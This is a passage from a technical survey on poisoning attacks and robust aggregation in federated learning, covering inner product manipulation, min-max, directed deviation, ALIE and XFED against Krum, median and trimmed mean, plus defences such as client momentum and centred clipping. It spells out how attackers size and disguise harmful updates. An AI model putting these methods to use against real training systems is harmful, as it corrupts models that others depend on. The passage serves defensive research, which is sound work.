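| | 0 | Training stalls | 0.52 |
| | −10 | Training succeeds | 5.32 |
| Krum, 11 attackers | 0.1 | Training fails | 0.52 |
| | 0.5 | Training fails | 0.34 |
| | 1 | Training fails | 0.12 |
| | 10 | Training succeeds | −3.84 |

To reverse the plain mean, the attackers would need λ above 13/12 (about 1.08) in the first case and above 14/11 (about 1.27) in the second. Krum therefore failed at the three values that would only have slowed plain averaging, but succeeded at the one that would have made plain averaging increase the loss. The λ = −10 row is hardly an attack, since a negative λ points the attackers' updates in the right direction.

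The median depends on how many values lie on each side of it, not how far away they are, so attackers can send long vectors without weakening the attack. At λ = 0, the attackers send 12 zeros. If at least one honest value is below zero and at least one is above, the 13th of the 25 sorted values is zero. When the gradient is small compared with the noise, this happens in almost every coordinate, and training stalls. At λ = 0.1, the median is usually −0.1 times the honest mean, which is a small step backwards. Increasing λ makes this step larger until it reaches the most extreme honest value.

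This helps explain why the attack at λ = 0.5 in the tests by Li and colleagues hurt the median much more than plain averaging. The five attackers' values were close to zero, in the middle of the 15 honest values, so they were likely to become the median.

Krum measures distances, so long vectors put attackers at a disadvantage. A rough calculation shows how much. Suppose the noise in each honest update is independent, has typical length s and is spread over many coordinates. Two honest updates are then about 2s² apart in squared distance, and an honest client's twelve neighbours give it a score of about 24s². With 14 honest clients, the squared distance from an attacker to an honest update is about

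(1 + λ)²‖g‖² + (1 + (λ² + 2λ)/14)s²

and an attacker's score is twice this amount. Krum selects the attackers' vector as long as the gradient is shorter than about 3.0s at λ = 0.1, 1.6s at λ = 1 and 0.14s at λ = 10. Short vectors therefore succeed much earlier in training. The price is speed, because a step of −0.1ḡ does little damage in any one round.

Earlier tests had missed both weaknesses. Blanchard and colleagues had tested Krum against an opposing vector, but they made it very long. Yin and colleagues had attacked the median by changing each label to 9 minus its value. According to Xie and colleagues, this probably scattered the attackers' values on both sides of the honest ones.

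### How much the attack depends on its assumptions

In the experiment, attackers made up 48 percent of the clients under the median and 44 percent under Krum. The attack weakens gradually as the share of attackers falls. In the table for 25 clients, the limit for the median falls from 1.67σ with 12 attackers to 0.31σ with 5. For Krum at λ = 0.1, the rough calculation gives a limit of 3.0s with 11 attackers and 1.1s with 5.

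The attackers also knew every honest gradient. If they instead had to guess the sign of each coordinate from the average of their own gradients, they would often be wrong near an optimum. With normal noise, 5 attackers among 25 clients would guess wrong so often that they could cancel at most 56 percent of a coordinate's gradient on average. Training would slow but not stall. Eight attackers could still reverse small gradients and would leave an error floor of about 0.54σ, compared with 0.62σ if they knew the true sign.

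This calculation also relies on the 2019 paper's assumption that all workers draw their data from the same distribution. If clients' data differ, the attackers' guess gets worse, but the honest updates also spread out, which makes an opposing update harder to distinguish from them. The 2019 results therefore do not show whether the attack is easier or harder in a typical federated system.

### Current rules under the same attack

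Newer theory still bounds a distance, but it also works out the error floor that follows. Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2026), in *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness*, analyse rules that satisfy

‖a − ḡ‖² ≤ ν · (average of ‖gᵢ − ḡ‖² over the honest clients)

For strongly convex losses, they show that gradient descent with such a rule converges to an error floor that grows with ν, provided the honest clients' gradients do not differ too much. No rule can have a ν below f/(n − 2f). In the bounds they list, the trimmed mean's coefficient falls to zero as the number of attackers does, while Krum's never falls below 6. This makes sense, since Krum returns a single client's update, noise included, even when nobody is attacking.

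Inner product manipulation remains a standard test, but papers use very different values of λ. *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication* (2026) sets it to 0.1, and *Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions* (2026) sets it to 10 with 20 honest clients. Under plain averaging, three attackers at λ = 10 outweigh 20 honest clients, whereas attackers at λ = 0.1 would have to make up 91 percent of all clients just to stall training. Gaucher and colleagues search for the most harmful value instead of fixing one. A good result against this attack therefore means little unless the paper reports λ and the number of attackers.

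Krum can fail completely with far fewer attackers than in 2019. In *SWB-DM*, Saranraj, Saranya and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, 4 of them hostile, and selected 10 per round. The attackers sent updates as long as the honest ones but in the opposite direction. Accuracy with Krum was 10.00 percent, no better than guessing, compared with 51.15 percent under an attack that stays within the normal spread of honest updates. Each run lasted only ten rounds, and random selection would exceed the two attackers Krum was set to tolerate (f = 2) in about 29 percent of rounds. The same was true for the other attack, so selection alone cannot explain the difference.

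The same study tested Bulyan, which applies a Krum-like selection repeatedly and then takes a trimmed mean. Bulyan requires n ≥ 4f + 3. With 11 clients per round and f = 2, which just meets this condition, accuracy was about 52 percent. With f = 3, which violates it, accuracy was 10.00 percent.

Other rules degrade less abruptly. *Exploit Gradient Skewness to Circumvent Byzantine Defenses for Federated Learning* (2025) tested seven robust rules on CIFAR-10, and all stayed well above guessing under the attack. Accuracy ranged from 47.55 percent for Multi-Krum to 62.30 percent for DnC, with the median at 51.68 percent. *A Weighted Loss Approach to Robust Federated Learning under Data Heterogeneity* (2025) tested nearest-neighbour mixing, which replaces each update with the average of its closest neighbours before the server combines them. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 73.5 percent with two attackers,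 71.4 with four and 66.4 with six, but fell to 36.9 with eight. In *Convergence of Byzantine-Resilient Gradient Tracking via Probabilistic Edge Dropout*, Dezhboro, Maleki and colleagues (2026) report a gain of up to 4.3 percentage points over the trimmed mean on MNIST when training without a central server, under the stealthier of their test attacks.

*Byzantine-Robust Muon* (Malinovsky, Demidovich and Richtárik, 2026) tested several lengths of opposing vector on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers, 5 of them hostile, whose data differed greatly. The workers sent running averages of their gradients, which reduces the noise that the attack exploits. The server combined these averages using a version of the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. When the server scaled every step to a fixed length, accuracy fell from 49.0 percent without an attack to 42.3 percent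 at λ = 0.1 and 34.8 percent at λ = 1. Muon, an optimiser that evens out the size of each step across the directions of a weight matrix, did much better. With eight attackers, it reached 69.1 percent when the workers' data differed greatly and 90.1 percent when their data were similar.

Under the milder attacks in that study, the plain mean did at least as well as the geometric median. The formula for c suggests why. With 5 attackers among 25, c is 0.78 at λ = 0.1 and 0.6 at λ = 1, so the mean is shorter but still points in the right direction, and an optimiser that sets its own step length compensates for the shortening. At λ = 5, c is negative and the mean would step backwards. The geometric median gave only partial protection at λ = 5. A small vision transformer trained with Muon reached 31.7 percent accuracy, compared with 66.5 percent without an attack. A different network, already trained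 for 500 rounds without attackers, lost much less over a further 200 rounds under attack, ending at 85.0 percent instead of 91.4.

If most clients are attackers, the server needs another source of information about the right direction. Shestakov, Aletov and Beznosikov (2026), in *On Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms for Byzantine-Robust Optimization*, ran the attack on CIFAR-10 with 7 hostile clients out of 10. Neither plain averaging nor centered clipping, which limits how far each update can move the result, ever rose above 10 percent accuracy. Four methods that test updates against a small trusted data set reached between 63 and 83 percent. The best of them applies the 2019 criterion directly. It computes a gradient on the trusted data and discards any update whose inner product with that gradient is too small for the update's length. FLTrust, an older method that also compares updates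 with a trusted reference, reached only 10.1 percent. This is surprising because FLTrust should give no weight to updates that point against its reference, and it never fell to the level of guessing in tests by Saranraj and colleagues, where at most 30 percent of clients were hostile.

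## Attack updates fitted to the server's aggregation rule

An attacker who picks λ in advance may choose an ineffective value. In tests by Xie and colleagues, Krum failed at λ = 1 but withstood λ = 10. Later attacks instead search in every round for the largest harmful update that the aggregation rule will still accept.

### A harmful direction and a search for its size

Most of these attacks build an update of the form

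v = r + γp

where r is a reference point, often the honest mean ḡ, p is a harmful direction, and γ sets how far the attackers move. If p points straight against ḡ and has length 1, then v equals −λḡ with λ = γ/‖ḡ‖ − 1, so plain reversal is a special case.

In *Manipulating the Byzantine*, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2021) fix p and search for γ. The attackers run their own copy of the server's rule, start with a large γ and reduce it until the rule accepts the update. They then adjust γ in ever smaller steps to find the largest value that the rule accepts. Krum accepts an update if it selects the attackers' vector. The median and the trimmed mean never reject a whole update, so against them the attackers look for the γ that moves the combined step furthest from ḡ. In the nine-value Krum example above, this search would move the attackers' value from −0.1 to −0.22.

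A defence needs to be tested with an attack fitted to it, because a fixed attack can miss its weak point. With 20 percent attackers on Purchase-100, an older attack lowered the trimmed mean's accuracy by 1.8 points, while the fitted one lowered it by 23.4. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr also attacked their own defence, DnC, which finds the direction in which the updates vary most and removes those furthest along it. The attack fitted to DnC did more harm than any other they tried on it, but lowered accuracy by only 6.1 points on CIFAR-10. The best of the earlier rules lost up to 36.8 points. Even a fitted attack gives only a lower bound on the possible harm, since they tried three attack directions and left the search for the best one to later work.

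The main designs differ in where they start, which way they move and what limits them.

| Attack | Starting point | Direction | Limit on size | Must know the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directed deviation, against Krum | The current model | Each parameter against its honest movement | Krum must select the result | Yes |
| Min-max | ḡ | Against ḡ, or another fixed direction | The largest distance between two honest updates | No |
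| Min-sum | ḡ | The same | The total squared distance of the most outlying honest update | No |
| Projected gradient ascent | The current model | Up the loss | A length that the rule accepts | Yes |

### Directed deviation

Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, push each parameter against the direction in which it would have moved. Let sⱼ be +1 if an honest round would increase parameter j, and −1 if it would decrease it. The attackers maximise

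Σⱼ sⱼ(wⱼ − w′ⱼ)

where w is the model the server would produce without an attack and w′ is the one it produces under attack. Fang and colleagues also tried maximising the plain distance between the two models. This worked about as well against Krum but much worse against the median and the trimmed mean.

Against Krum, the attackers take the current model and shift every parameter by the same amount against sⱼ. They start from an upper bound on the shift and halve it until Krum selects the result. The other attackers send models very close to this one, so that it has near neighbours. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr point out that the search stops at the first shift that works. Because each step halves the shift, this may be little more than half the largest shift Krum would have accepted.

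The attackers target the median and the trimmed mean with the crowding attack described in the previous section. They submit values just beyond the most extreme honest value of each parameter, because values further out would only be easier to notice.

Attackers who cannot see the honest models guess each sⱼ from the average of their own honestly trained models. In one test with 100 clients, the guess was right for 76 percent of the parameters. To get beyond the honest values, the attackers choose values three to four standard deviations from the mean of their own models. With 80 honest clients and normally distributed values, a value three standard deviations from the mean would be beyond every honest value about 90 percent of the time.

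Fang and colleagues trained a neural network on MNIST with 100 clients, 20 of them hostile. The clients had different data, and each took one local step per round.

| Rule | Accuracy without attack | Attackers see only their own clients | Attackers see every client |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 89% | 25% | 23% |
| Trimmed mean | 94% | 86% | 77% |
| Median | 94% | 72% | 68% |

The training error still fell until it levelled off, so an operator watching for a sudden rise would have seen nothing unusual.

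This attack works much better when the attacker knows the server's aggregation rule. In a test with a simpler classifier, updates built for the trimmed mean left Krum's error rate unchanged at 14 percent. Updates built for Krum raised the trimmed mean's error rate only from 12 to 15 percent.

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr repeated the attack on MNIST with similar data on every client. When the attackers could see only the clients they controlled, the attack lowered Krum's accuracy by 17.4 points, compared with 64 in the original test. The two tests used different networks and training settings, but the difference in data probably explains part of the gap, because harmful updates stand out less when honest updates differ from one another.

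### Min-max and min-sum

Because an operator can keep the aggregation rule secret, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr designed two attacks that depend only on the honest updates. They reasoned that a rule that filters out outliers is unlikely to reject an update that is no more of an outlier than some honest ones. In both attacks, all attackers send the same vector v and make γ as large as a distance limit allows.

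Min-max: maxᵢ ‖v − gᵢ‖ ≤ maxᵢⱼ ‖gᵢ − gⱼ‖

Min-sum: Σᵢ ‖v − gᵢ‖² ≤ maxᵢ Σⱼ ‖gᵢ − gⱼ‖²

Here i and j index the honest updates. Min-max requires v's distance from every honest update to be at most the largest distance between any two honest updates. Min-sum requires the sum of v's squared distances to the honest updates to be at most the largest such sum for any honest update.

To illustrate the limit, suppose a model has one parameter, four honest clients send 0.7, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.3, so that ḡ = 1, and one attacker joins them. The largest gap between any two honest values is 0.6, so the attacker can go down to 0.7, which is 0.6 from the highest value, but no lower. The other rows of the table keep the same mean and widen the spread.

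| Honest values | Largest gap | Attacker sends | Equivalent λ | Mean of all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.9, 1.1, 1.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | −0.7 | 0.94 |
| −0.5, 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 | 3 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| −2, 0, 2, 4 | 6 | −2 | 2 | 0.4 |
| −5, −1, 3, 7 | 12 | −5 | 5 | −0.2 |

The permitted deviation from the mean is half the largest gap, so it grows in proportion to the spread. In the first row, the attacker has to send a positive value, which helps training only slightly less than an honest client's update would. The last row is the only one where λ exceeds 4, the threshold for one attacker in five, and the mean changes sign.

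Min-sum gives the same four values here. Its condition simplifies because the total squared distance from any point to the honest updates equals a constant plus the number of honest updates times that point's squared distance from ḡ. The attackers can therefore move as far from ḡ as the furthest honest update, but no further.

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's claim that min-max searches a much larger region than min-sum holds for some arrangements of honest updates but not all. With honest values of 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.3, for example, min-max can go no lower than 0.8, while min-sum can reach 0.7.

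A min-max attacker can never go beyond the most extreme honest value in a model with one parameter, but it can go far beyond it in a model with many. Suppose each honest update differs from ḡ by independent noise of length s, spread evenly over d parameters. Two honest updates are then about 1.4s apart, and the attackers can move about s away from ḡ. Honest updates are just as far from ḡ, but their noise points in many different directions, so along any single direction an honest update typically strays by only s/√d. In a model with a million parameters, that is a thousandth of s. The attackers put their whole deviation into one direction, where in such a model it is about a thousand times the normal variation, yet their distance from the other updates looks ordinary. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) still lists min-max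 and min-sum as attacks that evade distance-based defences.

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr tested the attacks on CIFAR-10 with 50 clients, 10 of them hostile. Each client computed one gradient per round. In the results below, the attackers saw only the honest gradients of the clients they controlled. The last four columns give the loss of accuracy in percentage points.

| Rule | Accuracy without attack | Directed deviation | Fitted to the rule | Min-max | Min-sum |
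|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 53.5% | 19.8 | 43.1 | 13.7 | 30.2 |
| Multi-Krum | 67.6% | 11.2 | 35.3 | 31.7 | 30.4 |
| Bulyan | 66.9% | 11.8 | 34.6 | 40.6 | 41.1 |
| Trimmed mean | 67.7% | 12.9 | 45.0 | 38.7 | 27.9 |
| Median | 65.5% | 12.6 | 39.1 | 34.1 | 39.5 |

Bulyan lost more to the two attacks that ignore the aggregation rule than to the one fitted to it, so the fitted attack was not the worst case. Seeing every honest gradient helped the attackers little in most of these tests. It helped much more on FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters in which each client holds one person's writing. On that dataset, Krum lost 30.0 points to the fitted attack when the attackers knew the honest gradients and 2.9 when they did not.

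These CIFAR-10 accuracy losses are weak evidence about reversed gradients, because the min-max and min-sum attackers subtracted a multiple of each coordinate's standard deviation, whatever the sign of the gradient, instead of moving against ḡ. In the fitted attack on Multi-Krum, this direction lowered accuracy by 36.8 points, compared with 14.2 for moving against ḡ. On Purchase-100, moving against ḡ worked best, and min-max lowered accuracy by 26.8 points with the trimmed mean and 13.4 with the median. On MNIST, the most effective direction was the reversed sign of each coordinate, but min-max lowered accuracy by only 3.4 points with the median.

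### When the permitted reversal is too small

Zheng and colleagues found that min-max and min-sum do little harm when clients train for several passes over their data before sending an update. In their tests, clients made five passes per round and 20 percent were hostile. On Purchase-100 and EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, min-max did no serious damage even when the server used plain averaging.

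They explained this by rewriting the attack as a reversal with a changing λ. On Purchase-100, λ moved between −1 and 2 during training, below the threshold of 4 for this attacker share. Even at λ = 2, the average combined step keeps 40 percent of its normal length and still points in the right direction. At λ = −1, the attackers send the honest mean.

Attackers who move against the honest mean ḡ reverse the overall mean only if γ is greater than ‖ḡ‖/δ, which is five times the length of ḡ when δ is 20 percent. Min-max limits γ to about s, so reversing the mean at that δ would require the noise in the honest updates to be about five times as long as the part they share.

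Longer local training makes this less likely. Each client in the Purchase-100 test had 500 examples and used batches of 32. A full pass averages over about 16 times as many examples as one batch, which reduces the random error by a factor of about 4 if the gradient changes little during the pass. Fang and colleagues similarly found in 2019 that more local steps made the honest models more alike and lowered the error rate under attack, although ten steps did not remove the harm.

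The result does not hold for every system. Mouri and colleagues found that min-max, with attackers making up 20 percent of clients, lowered the accuracy of plain averaging by 17.7 points on MNIST and 22.1 on CIFAR-10. Drops of this size are consistent with an attack that slows training without reversing it. In the same MNIST test, directed deviation lowered accuracy by 85.2 points, leaving the model about as accurate as guessing.

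*FedGraM* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested min-max against the trimmed mean on CIFAR-10, with 500 clients holding different data and 10 percent of them selected per round. The best accuracy in each run was 70.7 percent with 5 percent attackers, 61.1 with 10 percent and 50.8 with 15 percent. The attack may have done more harm here because different data widen the spread of honest updates, which raises the permitted γ. Another possible reason is that the threshold applies only to the mean, and a smaller reversal can damage a robust rule.

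The min-max limit can also be stricter than the server's rule requires. When Zheng and colleagues sent a plain reversal with λ = 3 on Purchase-100, a higher value than min-max had allowed at any point, Multi-Krum's accuracy fell from 81.7 to 26.3 percent. An attacker who follows the min-max limit may therefore do less damage than the rule would have allowed, and a defence that withstands min-max may still fail against plain reversal.

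### Projected gradient ascent

The attacks so far take their direction from the honest updates. Shejwalkar and colleagues, in their later paper on large deployments, take it from the loss itself. Their projected gradient ascent attack has four steps:

1. The attackers compute honest updates on their own data and record the average length.
2. Starting from the current model, they train to raise the loss on those data.
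3. They rescale the resulting update to the recorded length.
4. They try several multiples of it on a copy of the server's rule and send the one that moves the combined step furthest from the honest mean.

The direction in step 2 depends on the current model and on how the loss changes along the whole path, so it isn't necessarily exactly opposite to ḡ. Step 3 keeps only the direction and removes the extra length produced by taking many ascent steps.

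The last step depends on the server's aggregation rule. Plain averaging doesn't limit the size of updates, so the attackers can multiply theirs by a number as large as 10²⁰. Under norm bounding, they scale the update to exactly the limit τ, which the paper assumes they know. They also need the current model and honest data from the compromised clients, and they may share these data with one another.

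Rescaling to the length of a single honest update can still leave the attackers with some amplification, because averaging cancels noise and so makes the honest mean ḡ shorter than a noisy honest update. If the noise is twice as long as ḡ and the attack points directly against ḡ, λ is about 2.2. For λ to reach 4, the threshold for 20 percent attackers, the noise would have to be about 3.9 times as long as ḡ.

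Shejwalkar and colleagues tested the attack on FEMNIST, CIFAR-10 and Purchase-100 against plain averaging, norm bounding, Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean. With 1 percent of clients malicious, models trained with the three robust rules lost less than one percentage point of accuracy in most settings.

### Attacks with less knowledge or no collusion

XFED, the non-collusive attack by Mouri and colleagues, works without knowledge of the server's rule. Each compromised client uses only its own data and the global models it has received. It trains an honest local model φ and sends

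φ − μφ/‖φ‖

A second version uses the signs of φ's parameters instead of φ itself.

An attacker without access to other clients' updates can't measure their spread, so it estimates μ from the history of the global model. For each parameter, it takes the median change between successive rounds and adds four times the median absolute deviation, a measure of spread that a few extreme rounds hardly affect. μ is the length of the resulting vector. Mouri and colleagues argue that, after enough rounds, the distance between successive global models is similar to the distance between honest local models.

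In these formulas, φ is the whole local model, not the change made during the round. As written, the attack therefore pulls the parameters towards zero instead of reversing the latest step. This may explain how it works without coordination. All clients start the round from the same global model, so their local models are similar and the attackers push in nearly the same direction. That direction also changes little from one round to the next.

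With 20 percent attackers on MNIST, XFED did about as well against the older rules as directed deviation, which relied on knowing the aggregation rule and the updates of all compromised clients. XFED reduced accuracy far more against FLAME, a defence designed against backdoors, than against the older rules. Mouri and colleagues did not test directed deviation against FLAME. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points.

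| Rule | XFED | Min-max | Directed deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 81.4 | 17.7 | 85.2 |
| Median | 12.2 | 11.4 | 14.3 |
| Trimmed mean | 15.2 | 13.6 | 21.3 |
| Multi-Krum | 12.5 | 9.1 | 11.9 |
| FLAME | 79.2 | 34.1 | – |

XFED still requires a history of global models. Mouri and colleagues assume that the server sends every new model to all clients. They also ran simulations with 50,000 clients, of which the server selected 500 per round. If devices instead receive the model only when selected, few devices in a system like the Japanese keyboard described earlier would collect enough models to estimate μ.

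*Good Gradients Poison Your Model* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) relaxes a different assumption. Its attack, BAPerturb, uses the server's previous update as the reference point instead of the current honest mean. The attackers look for an update that makes a small enough angle with this reference but lies at least a set distance from it, then flip the signs of some coordinates. They can still collude. It is unclear from the description whether they also need the honest updates, because in one formula they choose from the updates of all local clients.

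Zhao and colleagues simulated 1,000 clients on MNIST and selected 10 percent per round. The error rate under the trimmed mean was 68.9 percent with BAPerturb and 4.8 percent with min-max. The rates under Multi-Krum were 13.5 and 5.1 percent. But min-max harmed Multi-Krum more on CIFAR-10, where the error rate was 90.0 percent, compared with 45.6 percent for BAPerturb. The paper doesn't report the share of attackers in these tests, so it is hard to tell how many clients the attack needs to control.

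### Gradient ascent on chosen records

Gradient ascent can also be used without aiming to damage the model in general. Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr (2019), in *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning*, used it to test whether particular records were in other clients' training data. The attacker raises the loss on those records alone and watches how it changes in later rounds. If an honest client holds one of the records, that client's training pushes its loss sharply back down, while the loss on a record that no client holds falls less. In federated unlearning, a client that wants its data removed raises the loss on that data, usually within a limit on how far the model may move, and the remaining clients then continue training to repair any wider damage.

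## Small biases that add up over rounds, and defences that use memory

In the attacks in the previous section, the attacker looks for the largest update that the server will accept in each round. An attacker can instead send the same shift in every round, keeping it too small to stand out in any one of them. The shift adds up over time, while the random errors in honest updates largely cancel.

Suppose 20 honest clients and 5 attackers train a single parameter, and the noise in each honest update has standard deviation σ. Every attacker sends the honest mean plus 0.5σ. In any round, about 31 percent of honest updates are higher than that, so the server cannot pick out the attackers by their values. The attack moves the plain average by 0.1σ, while noise typically moves it by 0.22σ. The table shows how both effects accumulate over several rounds, before multiplying by the step size.

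| Rounds | Typical sum of the noise | Sum of the shift |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22σ | 0.1σ |
| 5 | 0.5σ | 0.5σ |
| 100 | 2.2σ | 10σ |
| 2,500 | 11σ | 250σ |

The drift stops once the loss pulls the model back as hard as the attack pushes it. On the toy loss w²/2, this happens 0.1σ from the optimum. Reducing the step size from η = 0.1 to 0.01 cuts the typical random error in w from 0.05σ to 0.016σ, but the model still settles 0.1σ from the optimum.

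### A shift within the honest spread

Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, built an attack on this principle, which later papers call ALIE. For each parameter, the attackers estimate the mean ḡ and the standard deviation σ of the honest updates, and all of them send

v = ḡ + zσ

If clients have similar data, the attackers can estimate both quantities from their own data. They choose z so that v is likely to become the median. For this they need s honest clients with values beyond v, where

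s = ⌊n/2 + 1⌋ − f

and they take the largest z for which Φ(z) < (n − s)/n. Here Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations above its mean. With 24 attackers among 50 clients, s is 2, (n − s)/n is 0.96 and z is 1.75.

This formula gives a slightly too large z, because only the 26 honest clients can supply the two values beyond v. At z = 1.75, at least two of them do so in only about 28 percent of rounds. *Byzantines can also Learn from History* (Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues, 2022) uses a version that counts only honest clients and gives z = 1.43. The difference matters little, because even when too few honest values lie beyond v, the median falls on or next to one of the highest honest values, which is still far from the mean.

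Baruch and colleagues tested the attack on CIFAR-10 with 51 clients, 20 percent of them hostile, and z = 1. This is a larger shift than their formula allows, since it gives a z of only about 0.5 for this many attackers. Accuracy without an attack was 59.6 percent. It dropped by 66 percent with Krum, 52 percent with Bulyan, 45 percent with the trimmed mean and 28 percent with plain averaging. These must be relative losses, since accuracy can't fall by 66 points from 59.6, so Krum ended near 20 percent accuracy and plain averaging near 43.

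Plain averaging did best because it dilutes the shift. Krum returns one client's whole update undiluted, and it is likely to select an attacker's because those are closer to the centre than most honest ones. Bulyan's first stage discards some honest updates, so the attackers make up a larger share of those that reach its trimmed mean.

In another test, Baruch and colleagues shifted the parameters of every client to see how large a shift training could tolerate. A shift of 0.5σ lowered accuracy from 96.1 to 89.0 percent on MNIST and from 59.6 to 28.4 percent on CIFAR-10. They attribute the larger drop on CIFAR-10 to clients disagreeing more on this harder task, which makes σ larger.

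An experiment by Özfatura and colleagues provides the best evidence that repetition causes the harm. They found that ALIE pushes the model in almost the same direction every round, because the standard deviations of the parameters change slowly. The cosine similarity between successive shifts (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) averaged 0.94. When they reversed the sign of the shift every other round, training with the trimmed mean converged normally, although each shift was as large as before.

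### An error floor for methods that ignore who sent what

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2021), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, proved that a defence cannot avoid this kind of error if its result stays the same when clients swap updates within a round. This applies to the mean, median, trimmed mean, Krum and Bulyan. It also applies to any of these rules combined with server momentum, which stores earlier combined steps but not which client sent each update.

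For any such method, there is a training problem on which the model wₜ after t rounds satisfies

E[F(wₜ)] − F(w*) ≥ C · δσ²/μ

- F is the loss and w* is the best model, so the left side is the average excess loss.
- δ is the attacker share.
- σ² is an upper limit on the variance of an honest client's gradient, added up over all parameters.
- μ is the smallest curvature of the loss. The theorem covers strongly convex losses, for which μ is above zero.
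- C is a fixed constant.

The theorem also requires δn to be at least 4(1 + log t), which means about 32 attackers for a run of 1,000 rounds.

The proof constructs two problems that look the same to the server but have different solutions. The first problem has no attackers. With μ = 1, σ = 1 and δ = 24 percent, each honest client's gradient is w − 5 with probability 4 percent and w otherwise, so the average gradient is w − 0.2 and the best model is w = 0.2. In the second problem, every honest client's gradient is w, so the best model is w = 0, but attackers send w − 5 just often enough to reproduce the mix of values in the first problem.

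A method that ignores who sent each value must give the same answer to both problems. Any answer is at least 0.1 away from one of the two optima, so its excess loss on that problem is at least 0.005. The mean solves the first problem and fails the second, while the median does the reverse. In general, the optima are √(δ/6) · σ/μ apart, so the excess loss is of order δσ²/μ. The condition on δn ensures that, with probability at least one half, there are enough attackers to imitate the random values in every round.

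A server that keeps records can tell the two problems apart, because the rare gradients come from different clients each time in the first problem but always from the same 24 percent in the second. This only works if the attackers keep the same identities. Karimireddy and colleagues note that if a different set of clients could be hostile in each round, the bound would apply to every method, including those that keep records. They suggest registering participants in advance to prevent this.

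The bound is an error floor that does not grow with the number of rounds, although Karimireddy and colleagues describe the result as eventual divergence. The floor is higher on flatter losses, because the model has to drift further before the gradient balances the attack. Reducing μ from 1 to 0.01 raises the floor a hundredfold. If the loss is flat in some direction, nothing stops the drift. The theorem gives only a minimum error, so a particular rule may do much worse.

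This floor for methods that ignore who sent each update remains even if clients draw new data in every round. Yin and colleagues proved a different floor, which applies to every algorithm but shrinks as each client gets more data.

### Averaging on the client

Karimireddy and colleagues also showed that no rule can estimate the honest mean in a single round with a squared error below the order of δρ², where ρ² is the expected squared distance between two honest updates. A better aggregation rule cannot get past this limit, but the clients can reduce ρ. In client momentum, each client keeps a running average of its own gradients and sends that instead of the latest gradient:

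mᵢ ← (1 − β)gᵢ + βmᵢ

With β = 0.9, the average covers roughly the last 10 gradients, and with β = 0.99 roughly the last 100. If the model moves slowly, this reduces the standard deviation of the honest noise to about 0.23σ at β = 0.9 and 0.07σ at β = 0.99, but a constant shift keeps its full size. The attackers in the first example, who added 0.5σ, would be 2.2 standard deviations from the honest mean at β = 0.9 and 7 at β = 0.99. To stay as well hidden as before, they would have to reduce the shift to 0.11σ or 0.035σ.

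Karimireddy and colleagues proved that client momentum removes the floor if the aggregation rule comes within a constant factor of the δρ² limit. Ignoring constants, the squared length of the gradient, averaged over T rounds, is then at most

√(σ²/T · (1/n + δ))

This bound falls to zero as T grows. With 25 clients and 20 percent attackers, the term in brackets is 0.24, compared with 0.04 without attackers, so the bound takes about six times as many rounds to reach a given level. The proof assumes that all honest clients draw data from the same distribution, that the attackers' identities are fixed, and that β moves closer to 1 in longer runs.

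Client momentum has practical limits too. It includes gradients from older versions of the model, so the server must take small steps. It also requires clients to take part many times, which phones in large deployments rarely do. It averages out random noise but not lasting differences between clients' data.

*Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication* proposes applying the running average twice, which roughly halves the remaining variance when 1 − β is small. Halving 1 − β in a single average would reduce the variance by about as much, with the same average delay, so lower variance alone is not a reason to average twice. The method is also meant to reduce the errors from clients compressing their updates.

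### Centred clipping

Karimireddy and colleagues combined client momentum with a new aggregation rule, centred clipping. The server starts from a reference point r, normally the previous round's combined step, and computes

r + (1/n) · Σ (mᵢ − r) · min(1, τ/‖mᵢ − r‖)

The server leaves an update unchanged if it is within distance τ of the reference, and otherwise pulls it towards the reference until it is τ away. Each client can therefore move the result by at most τ/n, and all attackers together by at most δτ. Norm bounding is the special case in which the reference is zero.

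Suppose r = 1, τ = 0.5 and the five values are those from the first section (−6, 0.7, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3). The server treats −6 as 0.5 and leaves the others unchanged, giving 0.92, compared with an honest mean of 1.025.

Unlike the median or Krum, centred clipping keeps part of every update. This matters even without attackers, because unusual honest updates may contain information that the others lack. Karimireddy and colleagues trained on a version of MNIST in which each class was half as large as the one before. The median, the geometric median and Krum learned only the two largest classes, which limited their accuracy to about 75 percent. Centred clipping did not have this problem.

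The guarantee for the rule applies when δ is at most 10 percent. After l repetitions of the clipping step, the expected squared distance from the honest mean is at most

3(9.7δ)ˡ · (initial squared distance) + 4000δρ²

The first term shrinks with each repetition, and the second has the best possible dependence on δ and ρ. But the constant is so large that the bound is not very informative about real systems. At δ = 10 percent, it allows a squared error of 400ρ². Karimireddy and colleagues did not try to optimise the constants, and their experiments used at least 20 percent attackers.

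Özfatura and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 in a similar setup, with 25 clients that held similar data, 5 of them attackers. Their version of the ALIE formula gives a z of only about 0.25 for this setup. The table shows accuracy under ALIE.

| Rule | No momentum | β = 0.9 | β = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centred clipping (τ = 1) | 36.9% | 80.1% | 84.6% |
| Trimmed mean | 49.6% | 71.8% | 82.9% |
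| Geometric median | 31.9% | 32.3% | 72.3% |

With a single attacker, accuracy was between 86 and 88 percent in all nine cases. Most of the protection came from momentum, since centred clipping without it did worse than the trimmed mean.

### An attack on the reference point

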